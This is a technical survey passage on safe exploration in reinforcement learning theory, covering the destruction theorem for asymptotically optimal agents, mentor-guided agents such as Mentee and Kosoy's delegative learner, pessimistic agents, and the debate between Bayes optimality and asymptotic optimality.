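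Call the environment with the lever and the red button "dud". In a second environment, "prize", the lever is the same and the button still destroys the agent on 1% of presses, but half of the presses bring a reward of 1 forever, starting at once, and the remaining 49% give nothing. Suppose the agent in "dud" has a positive chance of stopping after n presses. The same n results are possible in "prize", so it has a positive chance of stopping there too. Its value would then be 0.5 when about 0.89 was available, so it would not be strongly optimal. To be strongly optimal in both environments, the agent must keep pressing in "dud" until it is destroyed.

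Much of the harm comes from requiring success with probability one. If an agent instead gives up after ten presses without a prize, it survives but misses the prize in only 0.08% of runs in "prize". In "dud", its chance of being destroyed falls from 100% to 9.6%. The optimistic agent for noisy finite classes also accepts a small chance of failure.

A designer could also exclude every environment in which the dangerous action is worthwhile, but this works only if the designer already knows which actions are dangerous. People often avoid a dangerous experiment even when they can't rule out a reward. In the paper, one author recalls wondering as a child whether he would fly if he jumped from high enough up. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing a huge benefit.

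### Does it matter within a finite lifetime?

The theorem does not specify when the agent will be destroyed, and an asymptotically optimal agent can delay its first press of the red button for any finite time. The theorem alone therefore does not predict that a machine that runs for ten years will be destroyed. That risk depends on how dangerous each trial is and how many trials the machine runs in that time.

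Slow exploration keeps the agent safer for longer, but it also delays useful discoveries. If one press of the button in a thousand gave a prize, the agent that presses with probability 1/t would probably not have found it after a million steps.

### What counts as destruction?

"Inaccessible" covers some outcomes that are not harmful. An agent that permanently welds a cover over the red button has made its own destruction inaccessible, and it may have lost nothing else. Because the definition requires a fixed minimum probability ε, an outcome can also count as inaccessible while it is still possible. Suppose the button becomes safer with use, so that the nth press destroys the agent with probability 0.01/n². The agent can then press it forever and survive with probability 98.4%. The risk eventually falls below every fixed ε, so destruction counts as inaccessible, but nobody would call this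 agent incapacitated.

Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined. It could mean that all future rewards are zero, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. They suggest that any such definition could fail, for instance if the agent had arranged for a copy of itself to continue elsewhere.

Martin and colleagues compare two formal definitions of death. In the first, the environment stops producing percepts. In the second, the agent enters a state it can never leave and receives the same percept forever. An agent that maximises value behaves identically under both definitions if the reward in that final state is 0. Death is then the worst outcome if all other rewards lie between 0 and 1. If those rewards are shifted to lie between −1 and 0, death becomes the best outcome, and an agent that knows its environment seeks death.

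The destruction theorem does not depend on this choice, because it covers every event, whether or not anyone would welcome it. For example, a strongly optimal agent that repeatedly has a 1% chance of discovering a particular medicine will eventually discover it, unless it is destroyed or otherwise loses the opportunity first.

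## Can outside help or caution make exploration safe?

A strongly optimal agent has to try everything, including actions that may destroy it. Several researchers have therefore looked for weaker guarantees that an agent can meet more safely. Most of their proposals give the agent a *mentor*, a person or trusted program that can choose actions for it, and require only that the agent eventually do about as well as the mentor.

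### Mentee leaves exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues followed their destruction theorem with Mentee, an agent that takes Bayes-optimal actions except when it hands control to the mentor. Mentee has a second prior, over the mentor's possible policies, and updates it only on actions the mentor takes. It hands over the next step with probability

Σ_m Σ_k 1/(m²(m + 1)) · min{ 1, (η/m) · expected information gain },

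where η is a positive constant. The gain is what Mentee expects to learn, about both the environment and the mentor, from m steps under the mentor's control. As in Inq's rule, those m steps may have begun k steps ago, for any k from 0 to m − 1. If η = 1 and the mentor would teach Mentee about 0.1 bits at every step, each minimum is about 0.1 and Mentee defers with a probability of about 0.1.

Inq looks for the most informative plan, whereas Mentee learns only from whatever the mentor does. If the mentor never presses a red button, Mentee learns nothing about what the button does.

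With probability one, the chance that Mentee defers to the mentor tends to zero, and Mentee's value is eventually at least the mentor's, minus a gap that shrinks to zero. These results require the same conditions as Inq's, including a bounded effective horizon, and the prior over the mentor's policies must also have finite entropy and give the true policy positive weight. Once Mentee has little left to learn from the mentor, it can forecast what it would earn by following the mentor. If it expected to earn more that way than from its own plan, it would choose a different plan.

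The team tested an approximate version of Mentee in 10-by-10 mazes where falling into a trap gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee had a higher average reward than its mentor, and also than BayesExp, Inq and Thompson sampling, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps (plus or minus 2.5 points).

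The maze was an easy test of the steps Mentee took by itself. Its prior gave every unknown tile a one-in-four chance of being a trap, and the penalty was enormous, so a reward-maximiser had good reason to stay off unknown tiles. With a different prior, Mentee may risk a trap. Suppose a lever gives a reward of 0.5 per pull, and Mentee believes that pressing a red button has a 60% chance of giving a reward of 1 per step forever and a 40% chance of ending all reward. Pressing has an expected reward of 0.6 per step, so Mentee presses. If this ends all reward, the theorem still holds, because it compares Mentee with the mentor from Mentee's current position, where the mentor would earn nothing either. Cohen and colleagues say that they guarantee only safe exploration, and that poor generalisation could still lead Mentee to destroy itself while exploiting.

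### Planning for the worst plausible case

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, tried to make the agent's own choices cautious as well. Their agent ranks environments by posterior weight and keeps the fewest top-ranked ones whose weights add up to more than a fraction β of the total. It then picks the plan with the highest worst-case value across that set.

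Suppose the red button has a 97% chance of giving a reward of 1 forever and a 3% chance of ending all reward. At β = 0.95, the good case alone meets the threshold, so the agent presses. At β = 0.99, it must also consider the bad case, in which pressing is worth 0, so it stays with the lever, which gives 0.5. The extra caution saves it in 3% of cases and loses half the available reward in the other 97%. The agent can't guard against every environment, because a large class always contains one that punishes whatever it does.

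To decide whether to ask for help, the agent draws one environment and one mentor policy from its posterior and calculates what that mentor would earn there. It defers to the mentor if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its worst-case value is zero. Suppose the cautious agent above thinks the mentor has a 50% chance of pressing the button, and draws its margin uniformly between 0 and 2. It then defers with probability 0.97 · 0.5 · 0.25, or about 12%. If the mentor presses the button and the reward arrives, the agent can rule out the bad case.

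With geometric discounting, the agent's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls toward zero, as with Mentee. This requires the true rewards to stay above some positive minimum. Otherwise, the agent might keep estimating a worst-case value of zero and never stop deferring.

The new guarantee concerns *unprecedented events*. For a given event E, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own action is at least

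1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ)),

where w(μ) is the true environment's prior weight. The constant c_E compares this weight with that of a twin environment, which behaves identically until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Leike and Hutter used much the same device to build dogmatic priors. There the imaginary threat kept an agent from harmless actions, and here it keeps the agent from dangerous ones.

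Until E happens, the twin predicts everything as well as the truth does, so the ratio of their weights stays at c_E. The truth's weight is unlikely to fall far below its starting value. If β is close enough to 1, the twin therefore probably stays in the set of plausible environments. In the twin, any action that triggers E has a value of zero, so the agent takes another action or asks the mentor.

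The required caution can be extreme. If w(μ) = 0.01 and c_E = 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.9999999. The agent could be less cautious if it first watched the mentor act alone for a while. If the evidence from that period raised w(μ) to 0.5, the agent could leave out fifty times as much of its belief with the same guarantee.

Designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it, but some program must be able to recognise it from the agent's history and action, within the time and memory limits that define the agent's class of environments. The bound applies to each event separately, so ten events at 1% each could add up to a 10% risk. The bound also gives no protection against an event that has happened before.

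The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably also never be the first to discover a particular medicine.

It is not known how much reward the agent gives up at a given β. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent can outperform a mentor who tosses a coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 1/2. For any β, the agent chooses the better action more than half the time in the long run. For harder tasks, they argue informally that a 99% pessimistic agent should exploit any pattern it is more than 99% sure of, and that people very often miss such patterns. This seems plausible, but it is a guess about human mentors, and it gives little indication of how well the agent would do with β = 0.9999999.

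### Learning from an advisor who avoids traps

Neither guarantee specifies how long the agent needs, and both disregard its past mistakes. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) proved a bound on regret counted from the first step, in environments with traps. The bound covers only a much smaller class of N hypotheses about a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, and each hypothesis also specifies how the advisor behaves.

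The advisor must be *ε-sane*, meaning that in every state it takes only actions that preserve the best achievable long-run value, and it takes a long-run optimal action with probability above ε. It can otherwise be quite bad at the task.

The agent uses a form of Thompson sampling and drops hypotheses whose probability falls too low. Before it acts, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking the same action in that state. If any hypothesis does not, the action might lead to a trap, so the agent delegates to the advisor.

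In Hutter's heaven-and-hell example, the agent needs to delegate only once. A sane advisor takes action 0 in one environment and action 1 in the other, so its first action is safe and also shows the agent which environment it is in.

If γ is close enough to 1, the regret, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is at most a constant times

[ N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (b + 1) ]^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(1/4),

where A is the number of actions and b measures how costly recoverable mistakes can be. The number of delegations grows roughly as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999999 makes the agent look about 10,000 times further ahead. The limit on its regret then falls tenfold, while the number of delegations rises only about tenfold. But ten times as many hypotheses multiply the regret limit by more than 30, which rules out anything like the class of all computable environments.

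### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

An agent that never sees the same situation twice cannot check what its mentor does in each one. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) instead assumes that advice carries over between similar situations, a property it calls *local generalization*. Each situation is a point in n dimensions, and the agent's payoff at each step is its chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step. If the agent uses the mentor's advice from a nearby point, its payoff differs from what the mentor's advice for the current point would give by at most a constant L times the distance between the two points.

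It isn't enough by itself. Suppose L = 1 and a line is divided into 10,000 sections, where knowing the safer of two actions in one section doesn't reveal the safer action in the next. Over a million steps, an agent that asks 1,000 questions learns about at most 1,000 sections. If it guesses wrong in half of the others, it makes 450,000 mistakes. Each mistake adds an average risk of only 0.000025, but together they leave the agent about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe, while the mentor is certain to avoid it. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, the worst-case regret tends to 1 if the share of steps with questions tends to zero.

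The solution is to restrict the mentor's policy to a class that the agent knows. The class must be simple enough that it would be learnable if no mistake were catastrophic. Formally, it needs a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension together with inputs that do not concentrate too heavily in small regions. The algorithm learns to predict the mentor's action and takes the predicted action, but it asks the mentor if the current input is too far from the nearest one where the mentor recommended that action.

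For T = 1,000,000 steps in one dimension, ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 100 wrong predictions, each within 0.0001 of a point where the mentor gave the same advice. Together, these errors add about 1% to the risk of catastrophe. In n dimensions, this extra risk shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions the agent asks grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

That agent only avoids catastrophe, and the 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in a single run with irreversible actions. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) showed that it can in Markov decision processes with infinitely many states and no resets. Regret is the reward lost compared with a mentor who starts from the same state and follows its own path, so it includes reward the agent loses by falling into a trap.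 Both the regret and the number of questions grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

The proof relies on the agent never observing payoffs. The agent's behaviour therefore can't depend on them, so one run satisfies the catastrophe bound for every suitable payoff function at once, including those that represent the probabilities of moving from one state to another.

These rates get much worse as the number of dimensions grows. The table is again for a million steps and omits constants and logarithms, so it shows only the trend.

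| Quantity | 1 dimension | 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Extra risk of catastrophe (2024 result) | 1% | 52% |
| Share of steps with a question (2024 result) | 10% | 72% |
| Regret per step (2025 result) | 3% | 53% |
| Share of steps with a question (2025 result) | 3% | 53% |

Camera images and patient records have far more than ten dimensions. The guarantee still holds in the limit, but over realistic timescales the agent may be asking about most of what it sees.

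### Learning without a mentor

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with a safe option to do nothing. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or follows an existing policy, for a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy works well in one familiar situation, and its average reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from that situation.

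This limit on the rate of change makes cautious trials possible. In a run of T = one million steps, the agent tries the policy only in situations within a distance of ln T, or about 14, and always abstains outside that region. With L = 1, a mistake inside the region loses at most about 14 in reward, which later rewards can make up. A mistake at a distance of ten million could lose more than the agent can gain in the whole run. The agent divides the region into small cells, tries the policy in each, and stops using it in cells where the results show that it does harm.

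If situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution, regret grows as T^((n+1)/(n+2)), up to logarithmic factors, plus the expected number of steps outside the trusted region. Some limit of this kind is unavoidable, since Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret if every situation lies at a distance of T. In that case, a single trial may lose about as much as the agent could gain in the entire run.

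They also point out that no loss in this model is fully permanent, since a long enough run can always outweigh it. A trap is worse because the agent can never recover from it. Many machines also have no safe way to do nothing. For example, an autopilot cannot abstain in mid-flight.

### When the mentor fails

A mentor's mistakes do the most direct damage while the mentor is in control. Suppose a mentor has a 0.1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step it controls, and Mentee defers on 6.7% of its first 10,000 steps, as it did on average in the mazes. Mentee then has about a 51% chance of getting through those deferrals without a fatal mistake by the mentor. Deferral becomes rarer later, but the theorem doesn't imply that it ever stops.

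Such slips can also corrupt what the agent learns. Kosoy's agent treats an action as safe if the advisor might take it, so if the advisor has any chance of entering a trap, the agent may treat entering it as safe. The pessimistic agent loses its protection against an event once the mentor has caused that event. Plaut and colleagues' bounds compare the agent's performance with the mentor's, so they are not useful if the mentor is itself nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. In their 2024 paper, they suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

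A mentor who cannot foresee a danger may still avoid it. Both Cohen papers note that people may avoid a long, complicated and harmful sequence of actions simply because they would never think of it. A mentor who acts can therefore be safe without understanding the danger, while a supervisor who only watches and vetoes has to recognise it in time. Mentee keeps this benefit only while the mentor is acting, since its own planning may later find the sequence. The pessimistic agent probably won't carry out the sequence if the harm counts as an unprecedented event under the theorem.

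Local generalization fails when a new danger looks like something familiar. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumped at a diameter of 3 mm, advice about a 3 mm spot could be badly wrong for a 3.1 mm spot. An agent that compared spots by size alone would find the second spot familiar and would not ask for help.

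## Should an ideal agent be Bayes-optimal or asymptotically optimal?

A mentor can take over some of the most dangerous experiments, but designers still have to decide what counts as acting well when the agent chooses for itself. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter asked in what sense a rational agent can be optimal, and called this the most important, least defined and probably hardest of the open questions about AIXI's optimality. A useful criterion has to be strong enough to be meaningful, but some agent must be able to meet it.

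Hutter also mentioned an "easy way out", which is to declare AIXI optimal because it maximises expected reward by construction, as the Gittins index does in bandits. Theorems comparing AIXI with an agent that knows the true environment would then measure how much harder it is to act without that knowledge.

Leike's thesis later considered eight candidate criteria for optimality. No learner can get full reward at every step, or act perfectly in the true environment from the start. Every policy is Pareto optimal, and traps rule out sublinear regret. Probably no agent can guarantee near-optimality by a fixed time in such a large class of environments. "Balanced" Pareto optimality is equivalent to Bayes optimality. That leaves Bayes optimality and asymptotic optimality, and Leike prefers the latter because it does not depend on a prior. But Leike also lists serious faults in asymptotic optimality,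 and the thesis leaves Hutter's question unanswered.

### A hundred hidden arms

Leike and colleagues describe a bandit in which looking for the best arm is mostly a waste. One known arm gives a reward of 0.99 at every pull. Exactly one of 100 other arms gives 1 at every pull and the rest give 0, and the agent considers all 100 equally likely to be the good one. The Bayes-optimal agent pulls the known arm forever, at any discount factor up to about 0.9997. Over 100 steps, its total reward is 1 less than that of an agent that knew which arm was best.

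A Thompson sampler does much worse. Under every hypothesis it can draw, some hidden arm is best, so it never pulls the known arm. If it draws a new hypothesis after each pull, it tries 49.5 wrong arms on average and loses about 50. If it keeps each hypothesis for 44 steps, it has time for only three draws and loses about 98.

In a long enough run, however, the Thompson sampler loses less than the Bayes-optimal agent. It stops losing once it has found the good arm, while the Bayes-optimal agent keeps losing 0.01 per step. If one pull is enough to rule out a wrong arm, their expected losses are equal after about 5,000 steps. After a million steps, the Bayes-optimal agent has lost 10,000 and the Thompson sampler still about 50.

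The Bayes-optimal agent's failure to search for the hidden arm is not really an objection to Bayes optimality. With γ = 0.9, the agent gives practically no weight to step 5,000 when it makes its first choice. If its designers care about that step, they have chosen the wrong discount factor. With γ above about 0.9998, the Bayes-optimal agent searches for the hidden arm too.

The case for Bayes optimality is stronger when a failed test does permanent harm. Suppose a lever gives a reward of 0.7 per pull, and a red button either gives a reward of 1 forever or ends all reward. The Bayes-optimal agent presses the button only if it assigns the good outcome a probability above 0.7. At 0.5 it refuses, because pressing would lower its expected value by 0.2. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in both environments must eventually press, even if it assigns the good outcome a probability of only 0.01.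 If it never pressed, its value would stay 0.3 below the optimum in the environment where the button is good.

There is also an argument from consistency. In *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Sunehag and Hutter consider an agent that accepts or rejects contracts with uncertain payoffs. They prove that if its decisions satisfy a few simple axioms, there are probabilities under which every decision maximises expected value. An agent that violates the axioms can accept a certain loss. Suppose an agent pays 0.9 for a ticket worth 1 if a coin lands heads, and another 0.9 for a ticket worth 1 if the coin lands tails. The agent loses 0.8 either way, and no probabilities for heads and tails could justify both prices.

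### Where would a good prior come from?

Consistency does not determine which probabilities an agent should use. An agent can satisfy every axiom and still be nearly certain that a harmless button is deadly. Dogmatic priors show that nearly every policy is Bayes-optimal for some universal prior, so knowing that a policy is Bayes-optimal reveals very little about it unless we also know the prior.

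Leike shows that an agent that is Bayes-optimal under one universal prior can do very badly under another. The example uses an AIXI with mixture ξ and an environment in which that AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever, while any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. A new mixture gives this environment a weight of 99% and ξ the remaining 1%. Under the new mixture, the old AIXI has a value of at most 0.01, while any policy that starts with a different action has a value of at least 0.99. Leike concludes that AIXI is a *relative* theory of intelligence until someone finds new arguments for its optimality.

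One response is to find a better prior. An agent with reasonable beliefs already runs the tests that are worth running, so nobody has to force it to explore. Another response is to set a fixed learning period, in which an operator makes the agent try various actions before it takes control.

A learning period is unnecessary if the prior is good and may be useless if it is bad. A bad prior could favour a world that behaves exactly like ours, except that blowing up the sun has wonderful results. No acceptable amount of practice would refute that. A learning period helps with priors between these extremes, but the designers would need to know in advance that it was long enough to remove the bias.

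Choosing a sensible rate of exploration might still be easier than checking a prior over all computable environments, but the right amount of exploration depends on what the agent believes. Suppose two theories of physics fit all the evidence, and the only experiment that could separate them would destroy the world if one of them were true. Whether to run it depends on how probable that theory is, and an exploration rate set independently of the agent's beliefs can't account for that probability.

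Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of universal machine may matter in practice. To get a good prior, they propose collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor on it. This seems more promising than searching for a natural machine, because the data come from the world in which the agent will act. But it doesn't fully solve the problem, because most such data record the results of someone else's actions. A dogmatic agent could accept all of the data and still expect to be punished for taking the same actions itself.

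A reader of Cohen's LessWrong post *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* asked why the paper called for more work on mentors instead of recommending Bayes optimality, if exploring enough to become asymptotically optimal destroys the agent. Cohen replied that one can't say much about how far a Bayesian agent will explore or how much it will learn, because both depend on its prior. He agreed that such an agent balances learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one, but said that nothing ensures the balance is right. The simplest version of his proposal uses a Bayes-optimal agent and adds a mentor to make the trade-off less severe.

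### Success without the right prior

Asymptotic optimality is attractive mainly because the designers don't have to get the prior right. With Thompson sampling, for instance, even a dogmatic prior only delays good performance.

This also matters in games. If the two shops that wrongly feared a price war could both be asymptotically optimal, each would eventually test a price cut and learn that its fear was wrong. Kim and Lee prove that if every player is an AIQI agent whose predictor has a grain of truth, each player's policy eventually becomes an approximate best response to the others, so together they approach an approximate Nash equilibrium.

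Sunehag and Hutter came to think that maximising expected value was not enough. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes their 2015 paper as a full characterisation of rational agency that justifies optimistic exploration, and reports their finding that maximising expected utility alone can be strictly worse. In the two-lever example, an optimistic agent would try the right lever first and get 1 at every step, while the Bayes-optimal agent gets only 0.6. If the right lever never gave a reward, the optimistic agent would waste only one pull.

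Rational optimism needs different axioms from the 2011 ones. An agent that priced every ticket by its most favourable hypothesis would overpay for both coin tickets, and no single set of probabilities can justify both prices. Optimism is also dangerous where mistakes are permanent. In the example with the lever that gives a reward of 0.7, an optimistic agent presses the red button at once, because under its most favourable hypothesis doing so leads to a reward of 1 for ever.

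### What happens before the limit

Asymptotic optimality sets no time limit, and even an agent in a trap can satisfy it. Leike and colleagues point out that the lack of a time limit fits badly with discounting, which prioritizes the near future. At γ = 0.9, the first 44 steps carry 99% of the discount weight at the start but don't affect asymptotic optimality. An agent could therefore act like AIXI for 44 steps and then switch permanently to Thompson sampling. Its initial value would be within 0.01 of the Bayes optimum, and it would still be asymptotically optimal in mean.

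The two standards therefore hardly conflict when judged only from the first step. They conflict later, because a Bayes-optimal policy has to maximise expected value after every history. When the agent switches to Thompson sampling, it starts making tests that are not worth making according to its own beliefs.

Asymptotic optimality also does not remove the need to judge which environments are plausible, because the designers still choose the class. If they include an environment with a prior weight of 10^−300, the agent must eventually succeed in it. If they leave it out, the agent can ignore it. A Bayes-optimal agent acts almost the same whether or not that environment is included, which seems more reasonable for such a remote possibility.

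Another reader in the LessWrong discussion similarly objected that the theorem covers universes in which the laws of physics change tomorrow. People know this will not happen, the reader argued, so they can do well without such exhaustive exploration. Cohen answered that people are only "pretty sure" of it. He thought that with more realistic kinds of uncertainty, we have to either give up some knowledge or eventually destroy ourselves. He compared the cautious choice to slowing down science in areas where a discovery might be catastrophic.

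The objection holds for changes in physics, since nobody needs to try every possible action to test for them. But it does not help with a new machine or chemical whose effects are unknown. In that case the agent has to weigh the danger against the possible gain, and asymptotic optimality gives it no way to do so.

A third reader asked whether there could be a weaker guarantee that did not reduce to maximising expected utility. Cohen could offer only his theorem about mentors. The reader found alternatives hard to specify, because requiring a strategy to do well across a distribution of environments leads back to maximising expected utility. One idea was to compare the agent only with strategies too simple to contain the best answer. For instance, if describing the best policy took 1,000 symbols, the comparison might include only strategies that can be described in 100. But even a simple strategy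 can hit on the best answer by luck, and the reader had no precise proposal.

### Putting most of the prior on the mixture

Thompson sampling can come very close to Bayes optimality and keep its long-run guarantee if most of the prior weight goes to the mixture ξ itself, as Leike and colleagues suggest. For example, the agent could give ξ a permanent weight of 99%, so that it follows the Bayes-optimal policy in 99% of its draws, and divide the other 1% among the individual environments in the same proportions as in ξ.

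At γ = 0.9, with 44 steps per draw, the agent's initial value is then within about 0.02 of the Bayes optimum. In the bandit with 100 hidden arms, it loses about 2 over the first 100 steps, compared with 1 for the Bayes-optimal agent and 50 or more for ordinary Thompson sampling. But it needs about 5,000 draws on average to find the good arm, instead of about 50.

This compromise works well when tests do little harm, but it does not make the deadly button safe. Suppose the agent gives the good outcome a probability of 50%. In each draw it has a 1% chance of picking an individual environment, and half the time that is the one with the good button, so it presses with probability 0.005 per draw. By its own beliefs, this lowers its expected value by only about 0.001, so each draw is almost Bayes-optimal. But with probability one the agent eventually presses the button, after about 200 draws on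 average, whereas a Bayes-optimal agent would keep refusing.

The result also depends on ξ being a sensible mixture. If ξ is dogmatic, the agent follows the dogmatic policy in 99% of its draws until an observation from one of the other draws refutes the dogmatic belief.

### From every environment to the mixture

Kim and Lee connect the two standards in the limit. They prove that if an agent's optimality gap eventually stays within ε with probability one in every environment of a class, then its value in any mixture over that class eventually comes within ε of the Bayes optimum. The result applies to AIQI, given a grain of truth and geometric discounting, and to Inq, whose gap shrinks to zero.

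The result rests on an inequality that holds after any history h:

V∗_ξ(h) − V^π_ξ(h) ≤ Σ_ν w(ν | h) · [V∗_ν(h) − V^π_ν(h)].

The left side is how far the policy π falls short of Bayes optimality. The right side is its average optimality gap across the environments, weighted by the agent's current beliefs. The inequality holds because no policy can do better in an environment than the best policy for that environment. As evidence accumulates, environments in which the gap stays large lose their weight. For example, if the gap is at most 0.1 in environments with 98% of the weight, the shortfall is at most 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.118, since no gap exceeds 1.

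The theorem holds for every positive prior over the class, even a dogmatic one. AIQI's random actions eventually test the threat in such a prior. Whether the threat proves true or false, the prior no longer gives the agent a reason to change how it acts.

A Bayes-optimal agent need not be asymptotically optimal. AIXI is exactly optimal in its own mixture after every history, but it stays suboptimal forever in the "hidden prize" environment. An agent that keeps exploring forms different beliefs, and under those beliefs the two standards happen to require nearly the same behaviour.

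The theorem does not account for what the agent loses before it becomes Bayes-optimal. If AIQI presses the red button and all reward ends, every policy is worth 0 from then on, so AIQI is Bayes-optimal again at the next step, even though pressing the button had an expected loss of 0.2. Allowing a tolerance of ε removes the conflict only when the possible gain from exploring is small. With ε = 0.02, an agent in the bandit with 100 hidden arms can pull the known arm forever and meet both standards, because its value is only 0.01 below the optimum. An agent that refuses the possibly deadly button is 0.3 below the optimum if the button is good, so with ε = 0.1 it still has to press it.
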